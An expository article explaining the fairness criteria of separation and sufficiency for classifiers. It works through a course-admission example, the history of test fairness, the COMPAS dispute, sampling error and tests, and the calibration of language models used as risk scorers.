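# Separation and sufficiency: two fairness checks for classifiers, and what a failed separation check shows about the predictor

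## The setting: outcomes, predictions and groups

Separation and sufficiency are two statistical criteria for judging whether a predictor treats groups of people alike. A predictor here is any rule that uses information about a person to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Separation holds when the guess does not depend on a person's group once the true outcome is fixed. Sufficiency holds when the outcome does not depend on group once the guess is fixed. Both names come from the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), which sorts dozens of published fairness criteria into the families of separation, sufficiency and independence. Independence is simpler than the other two and ignores the outcome.

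Suppose a training course wants to admit the applicants who will complete it. Applicants come from two groups of 1,000 people each. The outcome, written Y, is 1 for an applicant who completes the course and 0 for one who does not. Group, written A, is the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, across which we want to compare treatment. The features, written X, are the information the predictor receives, such as school grades, years of work and answers on a form. They may or may not include group. Even when they don't, many features that each correlate weakly with group can together reveal it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a browsing history, which often reveals a person's gender even though no single website does.

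The prediction, Ŷ, can be a score between 0 and 1 or a decision, which is either 0 or 1. A threshold turns scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the course approves an applicant with a score of 0.62 and rejects one with 0.47. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad and the score is the probability of completing given the features, the best threshold is 0.5, which produces the fewest mistakes. A lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as a good one earns should approve only people whose chance of repaying is above 6/7, or about 0.86. A check on decisions therefore tests a score and a threshold together, and the same score can do well at one threshold and badly at another.

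Comparing predictions with outcomes requires knowing the outcomes, and institutions usually know them only for the people they accepted. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem, called selective labels (a label is the recorded value of an outcome), and gives the example of defendants held in jail before trial, who have no opportunity to be re-arrested. The course avoids the problem by admitting all 2,000 applicants in a trial year and computing a prediction for each without acting on it. Few real institutions could do this, but it means that every applicant in the example has a label, including those the predictor would have rejected.

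Predictor 1 returns only decisions. Set against what the applicants went on to do, they look like this:

| | Group 1, completed | Group 1, did not complete | Group 2, completed | Group 2, did not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | 100 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

Approved applicants who completed are true positives (TP), and approved applicants who did not are false positives (FP). Rejected applicants who completed anyway are false negatives (FN), and the rest are true negatives (TN). "Positive" means only that the decision was 1. The bottom row gives each group's base rate, the share of the group whose outcome is 1. The base rate is 50% in group 1 and 32% in group 2.

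The other four rates differ in which people go in the denominator.

| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 400/500 = 80% | 640/800 = 80% |

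The first two are computed down the columns of the counts and describe how the predictor classified people with a known outcome. The predictive values are computed along the rows and describe what happened to people with a known decision. TPR and PPV are easy to confuse, and in group 1 they are equal, but only because the number of approvals there happens to match the number of completers. In group 2 they differ. An approved applicant has an 80% chance of completing the course in either group, but an applicant who would complete it has an 80% chance of approval in group 1 and only a 50% chance in group 2.

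### Conditional independence

Both checks are statements of conditional independence, which means that once a third quantity is known, knowing one of the other two doesn't help predict the other. For example, suppose a school has 100 six-year-olds and 100 ten-year-olds, and 10 of the younger children and 80 of the older ones wear large shoes. Across the whole school, 82% of the children in large shoes read fluently, compared with 33% of those in small shoes, so shoe size seems to predict reading fairly well. But in both shoe-size groups, 20% of the six-year-olds and 90% of the ten-year-olds read fluently. Shoe size helps predict reading only because it is associated with age, so reading and shoe size are independent given age.

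Separation has the same form, with the prediction in place of reading, group in place of shoe size and the true outcome in place of age. It is written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Sufficiency swaps the prediction and the outcome, which gives Y ⊥ A | Ŷ.

Two independent quantities can also become dependent once a third is fixed. Two fair coin flips are independent, but if we know that the coins landed the same way up, we can infer one result from the other. So a predictor can give two groups the same distribution of predictions overall but different distributions among people with the same outcome.

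### Demographic parity

Independence with nothing held fixed, Ŷ ⊥ A, requires that the prediction not depend on group. For decisions, this means equal approval rates across groups, usually called demographic parity. Predictor 1 is far from satisfying it, with approval rates of 50% for group 1 and 20% for group 2.

A predictor that never made a mistake would also fail parity. It would approve exactly the people who complete, 500 from group 1 and 320 from group 2. To reach parity, the course would have to reject 180 completers from group 1, approve 180 people from group 2 who will not complete, or split the 180 between the two. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, trace this objection to Hardt, Price and Srebro, who in 2016 proposed equalised odds (equal TPR and equal FPR in every group) as a replacement. Hardt, Price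 and Srebro also objected that a company could choose applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, and still satisfy parity as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Barocas and colleagues add that the people chosen at random would then perform worse on the job, and their group's poor record would count against the next round of applicants.

When outcomes differ between groups, it is natural to want a criterion that takes them into account, but using one requires trusting the outcome. If group 2 completes less often because its schools were worse, or because the course schedules its exams during group 2's working hours, a criterion that takes completion as given also takes those causes as given. Someone who thinks the gap in outcomes is itself the injustice has a coherent reason to prefer parity, which arithmetic about perfect predictors does not refute.

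### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

Psychologists who worked on educational and employment tests worked out most of this first. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people soon asked whether standardised tests violated it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of research that this question prompted and matches its fairness criteria to modern ones.

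An early definition of test bias comes from Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*. She called a test biased for a group if predictions made from it are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. She examined whether one line could predict college results from Scholastic Aptitude Test scores for both Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the groups' lines. At the third, in the southwest, the predictions were too high for Black students, so by her definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Her definition is close to sufficiency, which concerns whether the same score means the same expected outcome in each group.

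Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select far fewer people from one group than could succeed. He wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate. Predictor 1 fails this requirement, since it approves 500 people in group 1, where 500 complete, but only 200 in group 2, where 320 complete. The same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the competing definitions of fairness as correlations between group, score and outcome. One of his four formulas corresponds roughly to sufficiency, one to separation and one to demographic parity. The fourth is Thorndike's rule, a compromise between sufficiency and separation that Darlington said might satisfy nobody.

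In *Bias in Selection*, Cole argued from the applicant's side that if a test predicts poorly for one group, choosing the people with the best predicted results sets a relatively higher bar for that group and so disadvantages its able members. She proposed that people who could succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. This is equal TPR, which Predictor 1 fails with 80% against 50%. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the matching condition for people who would not succeed. The two conditions together are equalised odds, a name introduced forty years later. Petersen and Novick also stated equal PPV together with equal NPV, but they endorsed neither pair.

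Then the work mostly stopped. The researchers had several conflicting criteria and had come to think that choosing between them was a matter of values, which no formula could settle. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing.

### The COMPAS dispute

The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts for estimating whether a defendant would reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), journalists at ProPublica, matched the scores of pretrial defendants in Broward County, Florida, to later criminal records. Scores ran from 1 to 10. They treated 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrests are an unreliable measure of crime because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people whom the police are more likely to arrest for the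 same conduct will look more criminal in the data. Here a decision of 1 means a prediction of reoffending, which is bad for the defendant, so a false positive is someone wrongly marked as a risk, whereas in the course example it was someone given a place who did not finish.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.85% | 23.45% |
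| TPR | 72.01% | 52.28% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were re-arrested, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe responded with predictive values. About the same share of people with higher-risk scores were re-arrested in both groups, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, so a judge could read the score the same way for either group. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. Both sides could use the same counts without making an arithmetical mistake. Later work showed that no imperfect predictor can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values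 across groups when base rates differ.

The counts contained a mistake that neither side noticed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom COMPAS had scored less than two years before the records ended, but had dropped the non-reoffenders from the same months. Removing those 998 people lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the true positive rates barely change, so ProPublica's comparison still holds. But PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widens the gap that Northpointe had to play down from four points to six. The uncorrected file became a standard benchmark for fairness research, and anyone who uses it to test sufficiency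 should make the correction first.

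## Separation and equalised odds: what to compute

Separation requires that P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a), the chance of prediction ŷ for people in group a with outcome y, be the same in every group for every ŷ and y. To check this, an auditor needs each person's prediction, recorded outcome and group, but not the features or the predictor's code.

When outcomes and decisions are both 0 or 1, separation comes down to two equations. Equal TPR means that the predictor approves the same share of the people who completed the course in every group. The shares it rejects then match too, because the two shares add up to 100%. Equal FPR is the same condition for the people who did not complete the course. Together the two equations are equalised odds, the criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

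Predictor 1 fails on both rates, with a TPR gap of 0.30 (80% for group 1 against 50% for group 2) and an FPR gap of 0.14 (20% against 5.9%). It approves group 1 at a higher rate both among people who finish and among people who don't. At group 1's TPR, it would have approved 256 of group 2's 320 completers instead of 160.

A predictor that never makes a mistake always satisfies equalised odds, since its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group. Hardt and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer the criterion to demographic parity. Equalised odds lets predictions depend on group, but only through the outcome. Their other objection to parity is that a company can satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and at random in another. Such a company would fail equalised odds. Selecting 20% of a group at random means approving 20% of the people who would succeed and 20% of those who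 would not, whereas selecting carefully means approving a larger share of those who would succeed, so the error rates differ even though the approval rates match.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* argues that equalised odds gives institutions an incentive to improve their predictions. An institution that predicts well for one group and badly for another cannot pass the check by adjusting how many people it approves. It has to predict better for the second group or accept worse predictions for the first, so the consequences of poor prediction move from the applicants to the institution, which can collect better data. Passing does not show that a predictor is accurate, though, because one that approves everybody has a TPR and an FPR of 100% in every group and also passes.

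### The score or the decision

If a score satisfies separation, so does every decision made from it with one common threshold. Completers in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so the same share of each lies above any cut, and likewise for non-completers. The reverse doesn't hold. Here is a score with three possible values, and the share of people who receive each:

| Score | Group 1, completed | Group 2, completed | Did not complete, either group |
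|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

With a threshold of 0.4, the course approves 80% of completers and 20% of non-completers in both groups, so its decisions satisfy equalised odds. With a threshold of 0.7, it approves 60% of group 1's completers and 30% of group 2's. If the course fills up and has to raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7, its decisions will stop satisfying equalised odds even though the predictor hasn't changed.

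Group-specific thresholds can do the opposite and spoil a score that passes. Change the table so that group 2's completers have the same scores as group 1's. The score now satisfies separation, but a threshold of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.7 for group 2 gives TPRs of 80% and 60%, and FPRs of 20% and 5%. (Institutions sometimes set different thresholds on purpose, to equalise the error rates of a score that fails. That is a repair, with costs of its own.)

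The usual way to see all thresholds at once is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold gives one point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the points trace a curve from (0, 0), where the predictor approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. For a separation check we draw one curve per group. In the table, group 1's curve goes through (0.05, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.80), and group 2's through (0.05, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.80). They meet at (0.20, 0.80), the point given by the threshold that passed. Hardt and colleagues point out that when the curves differ, thresholds can equalise both rates only where the curves meet, even if each group has its own threshold. Sometimes the curves meet only at the two ends, where everybody gets the same decision.

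A score satisfies separation if and only if the group curves agree at every threshold, and curves that coincide on a plot can still fail this condition. For example, if we take the earlier score that passes and subtract 0.1 from everyone in group 2, the plotted curves still coincide, because each depends only on how the score ranks people within a group. But a common threshold of 0.45 now approves 80% of group 1's completers and 60% of group 2's. The plot doesn't show this difference, so it is better to compare the rates at each threshold.

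*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) uses "threshold-invariant equalised odds" to mean passing the check at every threshold. This is the property to test when a vendor sells a score to many institutions that will each choose their own threshold, or when the threshold is likely to change. If one institution applies one fixed threshold, testing its decisions is enough, because those are what applicants experience.

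### The full criterion or half of it

Some auditors check only one of the two rates. Equal TPR alone is called equal opportunity, and equal FPR alone is called predictive equality. Which rate matters more depends on how each error affects people. In the course example, a false negative turns away someone who would have finished, so equal TPR addresses applicants' most likely complaint.

When outcome 1 is the bad result, as in the COMPAS data, a false positive harms the person being classified and a false negative benefits them, which is why ProPublica's case started from the FPR. Lenders also often code default as 1, and *Classification* warns that this reversed coding regularly causes confusion.

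Suppose we recode Predictor 1 so that outcome 1 means "did not complete" and decision 1 means "reject". The TPR is now the share of non-completers rejected, 80% in group 1 and 94% in group 2, and the FPR is the share of completers rejected, 20% and 50%. The full criterion still has the same two gaps, 0.14 and 0.30. But an auditor who checks only "equal TPR" out of habit now measures the 0.14 gap among non-completers and misses the 0.30 gap among completers. Writing the relaxation in words, such as "the share of completers we reject", is safer than using abbreviations.

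In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) put the rate of missed cases first for predictors of hospital readmission, because a patient wrongly marked as unlikely to be readmitted goes home without follow-up, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. They also put missed cases first for alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because in septic shock each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They add that the sepsis comparison should hold the alarm rate fixed, since a model can always miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. They choose calibration over either error rate for predicted risk of death in hospital, because doctors and families act on the probability itself.

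In child protection, a missed case leaves a child in danger, and a false alarm puts a family under investigation. An auditor who compares only one of these error rates across groups ignores the people harmed by the other error. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a child-protection screening tool, people call the abuse hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white ones. It adds that reported families then face more scrutiny and more requirements, which makes them more likely to fall short and so confirm the prediction.

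Roy and colleagues use EOD for the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, ignoring signs. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) uses EOD for the TPR gap alone, and AOD for the average of the two gaps with their signs kept. For Predictor 1, both versions of EOD are 0.30 and AOD is 0.22. AOD can be zero even when separation fails. One of the classifiers that Xi and colleagues simulated has a TPR 0.08 higher and an FPR 0.08 lower in one group than in the other. It classifies that group better on both measures, but the gaps cancel and its AOD is zero. Reporting both gaps with their signs avoids this problem and requires only one extra number.

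### More than two outcomes or groups

The definition of separation doesn't change when there are more groups or more outcomes, but the number of rates to compare grows. With several groups, the rates must match for every pair, and auditors usually report the largest gap.

Suppose the course has three results, fail, pass and distinction, and the predictor predicts one of them. For each true result, the share of people predicted to get each result must match across groups. That makes six free rates per group, compared with two for 0/1 outcomes. Checking that the predictor is right equally often in each group isn't enough. Among applicants who would pass, it might correctly predict a pass for 70% of each group, but predict distinction for the other 30% of group 1 and fail for the other 30% of group 2.

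*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two relaxations. Diagonal equality compares groups on how often the predictor is right about each class, and off-diagonal equality compares them on each kind of mistake separately. The paper proves that exact off-diagonal equality implies the full criterion, because the shares for each true class add up to one. The distinction therefore matters for measuring the size of a gap, but not when all gaps are zero.

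Grazioso and colleagues mainly criticise a common shortcut called one-versus-rest, which merges all classes but one and then applies the 0/1 formulas. Merging hides some mistakes. Once pass and distinction are a single category, confusing them no longer counts as an error. Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on three-class problems and computed the largest equalised odds gap with and without the shortcut. On the Adult income dataset, grouped by sex, the gap over all three classes was 0.33. One-versus-rest gave 0.09, 0.33 or 0.18 on the same predictions, depending on which class stood alone. It recovered the full gap only when it isolated the class with the worst disparity, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance. On a student dropout dataset, grouped by gender and international status, the full gap was 0.61 and the shortcut gave between 0.40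 and 0.45.

### Sampling error

How accurately a rate can be estimated depends on the number of people in that combination of group and outcome. The TPR for group 2 uses only its completers, so 320 of the group's 1,000 applicants count towards it. Hardt and colleagues set sampling aside because the rates are easy to estimate accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced, but they are often unbalanced.

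A rate r estimated from n people has variance r(1 − r)/n, and the variances of two groups add up when we take the difference. For Predictor 1's TPR gap:

- group 1: 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 = 0.00032
- group 2: 0.5 × 0.5 / 320 = 0.00078
- standard error of the gap: √(0.00032 + 0.00078) ≈ 0.033

The 95% interval for the TPR gap is 0.30 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.23 to 0.37. The FPR gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.020 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.18. Neither interval is close to zero. Most of the uncertainty in the TPR gap comes from group 2, so doubling group 1 to 2,000 applicants would reduce the gap's standard error only from 0.033 to 0.031.

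Testing both rates also gives two chances of a false alarm. Xi and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a predictor that satisfies separation will fail at least one of them 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, and their simulations gave 9.6%. Testing each at 2.5% lowers this to about 5%.

A permutation test gives the same answer with less theory. It takes all 820 completers, of whom the predictor approved 560, and randomly reassigns the group labels, 500 to one group and 320 to the other. It then computes the TPR gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The shuffled gaps show how large a gap chance produces when group is unrelated to approval. For Predictor 1, nearly all of them would lie within 0.07 of zero, and a gap of 0.30 would essentially never occur. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The same procedure,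 applied to the 1,180 people who did not complete, tests the FPR gap.

A permutation test for separation has to shuffle group labels within one outcome at a time. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people with base rates of 80% and 20%. The classifier was right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives in both groups, so there was no true gap. A test that shuffled group labels across everyone still reported a gap in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations, at a nominal rate of 5%. Shuffling everyone gives each group about 100 positives, but one group had about 160 and the other about 40. A rate based on 40 people is noisier, so the real gaps in true positive rate had a standard error of about 0.053, compared with 0.042 for the shuffled gaps. Shuffling the positives separately keeps those counts fixed. DiCiccio and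 colleagues' general remedy is to divide each gap by its own estimated standard error, which reduced false alarms to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap, which resamples people from the data with replacement to see how much the gap varies, gave false alarms 10.8% of the time.

Testing a whole score takes more data than testing one set of decisions. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) studies ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which education researchers use as a fairness measure. Large values can arise by chance, particularly when groups or outcomes are unbalanced. With 500 people in each group, the test had the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the areas under the two curves differed by at least 0.1. The area under an ROC curve is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 0.1 is a large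 difference. ABROCA also does not take into account the thresholds that produce each point on the curves, so it would be zero for the score that ran 0.1 lower throughout group 2.

### Small groups, and many of them

Suppose a third group has 125 applicants, of whom 40 complete the course. The predictor approves 28 of the 40, or 70%, against 80% in group 1. If 70% is its true rate for this group, the gap of 0.10 is real, and a capable applicant from the group is 1.5 times as likely to be turned away as one from group 1. But the standard error of the gap is 0.075, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, which includes zero. An audit of this size would detect a true gap of 0.10 only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 220 completers from the third group, which at a 32% base rate means nearly 700 applicants.

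A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a gap is small when one group has few positives. Roy and colleagues found this in synthetic patient data whose generating process they knew. The largest gap between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 positives, and they estimated that an audit with so few could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. They recommend reporting the number of positives in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap next to every result.

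Below a certain group size, no result can be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) works out this limit for demographic parity, and the same logic applies to error rates. If the TPR elsewhere is 50% and a group has four completers, the predictor could reject all four and the difference would still not be significant at the 5% level, because a predictor with a TPR of 50% would reject all four 6.25% of the time. Resampling doesn't help, because the bootstrap intervals that popular fairness toolkits offer are unreliable for extremely small samples (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025).

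With many groups, noise has the opposite effect and creates gaps. If ten groups have 50 completers each and the predictor's true TPR is 80% in all of them, each estimate has a standard error of 0.057, and the highest and lowest will differ by about 0.17 on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this makes the common summaries of gaps over many groups too high, and that ordinary bootstrap intervals don't fix the problem because they centre on the inflated figure. They propose measuring the variance of the rates across groups and subtracting the part due to sampling. On the Adult dataset, differences between groups were significant by the usual measures but not by the corrected one.

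This upward bias affects the multi-class results of Grazioso and colleagues, who take the largest gap over all classes and all pairs of groups in each tenth of the data, then average the ten results. Averaging does not remove the bias. The gap of 0.33 by sex is probably sound because it compares two large groups, but some of the 0.61 gap for gender and international status is likely to be noise.

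Even the rule of thumb of 30 people per cell gives a small sample. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes audits that required at least 30 positives and 30 negatives in a group before comparing error rates. In its diabetes data, one racial group that qualified had 43 readmissions from only 38 patients, and another had 31 from only 24, so some patients counted more than once. The study also re-ran its audits under different numerical settings, with a gap of 0.05 as the line between pass and fail. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained 0.05, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

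### Testing separation from pairwise judgments

All of this assumes that every person in the test data has a reliable label. For some outcomes, such as essay quality, people find it easier to say which of two items is better than to grade each one. Xi and colleagues proposed comparative separation for such data in January 2026. An assessor and the predictor compare the same pairs, and the criterion requires that the predictor's comparison not depend on the two people's groups once we know which of them the assessor ranked higher.

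For 0/1 outcomes, the predictor gets a pair right when it approves the person who completes and rejects the one who does not. The probability of this is the TPR of the completer's group times the true negative rate (1 − FPR) of the non-completer's group. Predictor 1 gets 75% of pairs right when the completer comes from group 1 and the non-completer from group 2, and 40% when the groups are swapped. It gets 64% right within group 1 and 47% within group 2. Comparative separation requires all four percentages to be equal. Xi and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the TPRs and FPRs are equal across groups, so comparative separation is equivalent to separation for 0/1 outcomes.

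If outcomes are evenly split, half of all random pairs contain two people with the same outcome, whom an assessor cannot rank. Xi and colleagues therefore calculate that a test needs about twice as many pairs as it would need labelled people. Their simulations agree fairly well. For three classifiers that violated separation, a test with 1,000 labels detected the violation 48%, 79% and 79% of the time, and a test with 2,000 pairs detected it 50%, 73% and 82% of the time.

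Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much easier the comparisons are for the assessors, which the experiments don't measure. Xi and colleagues built the pairs from existing labels in their tests on COMPAS and German credit data, and they leave trials with human judges to future work. The proof of equivalence also covers only 0/1 outcomes. On a dataset of software tasks with graded effort estimates, a method for reducing unfairness cut an estimate of the separation gap from 0.011 to 0.006, but the comparative test still detected violations in 31% of runs, compared with 33% before. Xi and colleagues suggest that the original gap may have been too small to matter, or that the two criteria are not equivalent when outcomes are graded.

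## Sufficiency and calibration by group: what to compute

Sufficiency requires that P(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), the chance of outcome y for people in group a with prediction ŷ, be the same in every group for every y and ŷ. An auditor needs the same data as for separation and changes only the denominator, which becomes the number of people in the group who received a given prediction.

For 0/1 outcomes and decisions, sufficiency means equal PPV and equal NPV across groups. Predictor 1 meets this condition exactly. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants complete the course and 80% of rejected applicants don't, so once we know the decision, knowing an applicant's group doesn't change the probability that they complete the course.

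Equal PPV alone is often called predictive parity, but Baer and colleagues use the term for both conditions together, as do Benger and Ligett (2026) in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list "conditional use accuracy", "test fairness" and "well calibration" as further criteria in the same family. Auditors who report predictive parity should therefore say whether they compared the rejected people too. In ProPublica's original COMPAS counts, the PPV gap was four points. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were re-arrested, a six-point gap that comparing PPV alone would miss.

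### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated if, for every value r, a share r of the people who score r have outcome 1. Calibration by group is stricter because this must hold within each group. Suppose that half of the people who score 0.6 come from each group, and that 70% of those in group 1 complete the course but only 50% of those in group 2 do. The overall rate is 60%, so the score is calibrated at 0.6, but it is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2.

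Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because if the outcome rate at score r is r in every group, it is the same in every group. The converse nearly holds. A score can satisfy sufficiency with the wrong numbers, as long as they are wrong in the same way for everybody:

| Score | Group 1: people | Group 1: completed | Group 2: people | Group 2: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 | 225 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
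| 0.5 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 360 | 216 (60%) |
| 0.3 | 350 | 35 (10%) | 590 | 59 (10%) |

This score satisfies sufficiency but isn't calibrated, since 90% of the people who score 0.8 complete, rather than 80%. Replacing 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.1 calibrates it in both groups.

*Classification* proves that a score satisfying sufficiency can always be relabelled so that it is calibrated by group. Let ℓ(r) be the outcome rate among people who score r, and replace each score r with ℓ(r). Sufficiency makes ℓ(r) the same in every group, so the same replacements work for everyone. The people with new score s are those whose old scores had an outcome rate of s, so in each group a share s of them have outcome 1. Old scores with the same outcome rate merge into one new score, which does no harm. If the rates differed by group, each group would need its own replacements, and no common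 relabelling could produce calibration by group.

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so they can be checked for sufficiency but not for calibration in the strict sense. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Benger and Ligett rely on this approximate sufficiency when they replace each of the ten scores with its overall reoffending rate and treat the result as calibrated in both groups.

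### Why ordinary training tends to produce it

The optimal score is the expected outcome given the features, E[Y | X = x]. It has the lowest expected squared error of any score that uses those features, and it is calibrated for every group that the features identify. For example, suppose we take all the applicants whose features give them a 60% chance of completing. If we select some of them by their features, each still has a 60% chance, so about 60% of those selected will complete. When the features include or determine group, we can select the members of group 2 this way. Learning algorithms are designed to approximate the optimal score, so they tend towards sufficiency even when it isn't an explicit goal.

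In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) bound a score's average calibration error within each group. The bound depends on the score's excess loss, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible score that uses both the features and group. With squared error as the loss, the average distance between a group's scores and its actual outcome rates at those scores is at most 2√(excess loss / the group's share of the population). An excess loss of 0.0001 caps this average distance at 0.028 for a group that makes up half of the population and at 0.089 for a group that makes up 5%. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and Liu and colleagues show that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this.

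The excess has three parts. The first comes from limited training data, and the second comes from using a type of model too simple to represent the best score. More data and a richer model shrink these two. The third is the information about the outcome that group membership provides beyond the features, and no amount of data on the same features removes it.

The third part explains a known failure of COMPAS. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) plots reoffending against the score for men and women in Broward County. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, while more than 60% of men did, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so the score overstates their risk because it ignores gender. Removing group from the inputs, which many people propose as a fairness measure, can therefore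 cause a sufficiency check to fail. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

Leaving out the group variable barely affects calibration by group when the other features reveal enough about group. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult income data, which has 14 features for 48,842 people. With gender and race among the features, the groups' outcome rates matched closely in every tenth of the score range. Without the group variable, the match was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% intervals still overlapped in every tenth. Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, but the gap also shrank as they added training data, as expected from the theory. *Classification* reports a similar check on newer census data from California, Texas and Florida. A random forest with standard settings, predicting income, was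 close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women.

Sufficiency is a by-product of fitting the data well, so passing the check is weak evidence that a developer tried to make the classifier fair. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration by group is an adequate standard only where we would expect ordinary machine learning, with enough data, to be fair.

### Language models as scorers

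The argument from training assumes that the model was trained on the outcome it predicts. A language model that estimates a person's chance of repaying a loan from a written description usually wasn't. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models descriptions of people from the US census and asked whether each earned more than $50,000. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts people into ten bins by score and averages the distance between the mean score and the outcome rate in each bin. With multiple-choice questions, the language models' errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63. The error of XGBoost, a standard method that builds decision trees from labelled data, rounded to 0.00. Asking for a numerical probability reduced the error of most models tuned to follow instructions, and cut GPT-4o mini's from 0.24 to 0.05.

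These errors don't by themselves violate sufficiency, since a score that is wrong in the same way for everybody can be fixed by relabelling it. But Cruz and colleagues also compared racial groups, and in the worst model, Mixtral 8x22B, Black people scored on average 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B the difference was 0.13. Most of the other models had no gap of this size, and some models without instruction tuning overestimated Black people's chances instead.

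Later work mostly measures calibration for everybody together. On 31 datasets, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that the scores of GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model were often consistently too high or too low, even when they ranked people well. Such errors are easy to correct with labelled data. One method is Platt scaling, which fits a one-variable regression of the outcome on the score. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a small DeepSeek model judged the emotional intensity of sentences, and Platt scaling with 1,000 labelled examples cut its error from 0.464 to 0.020. A single Platt curve for everybody can't remove a difference between groups, so Barocas and colleagues fit one per group.

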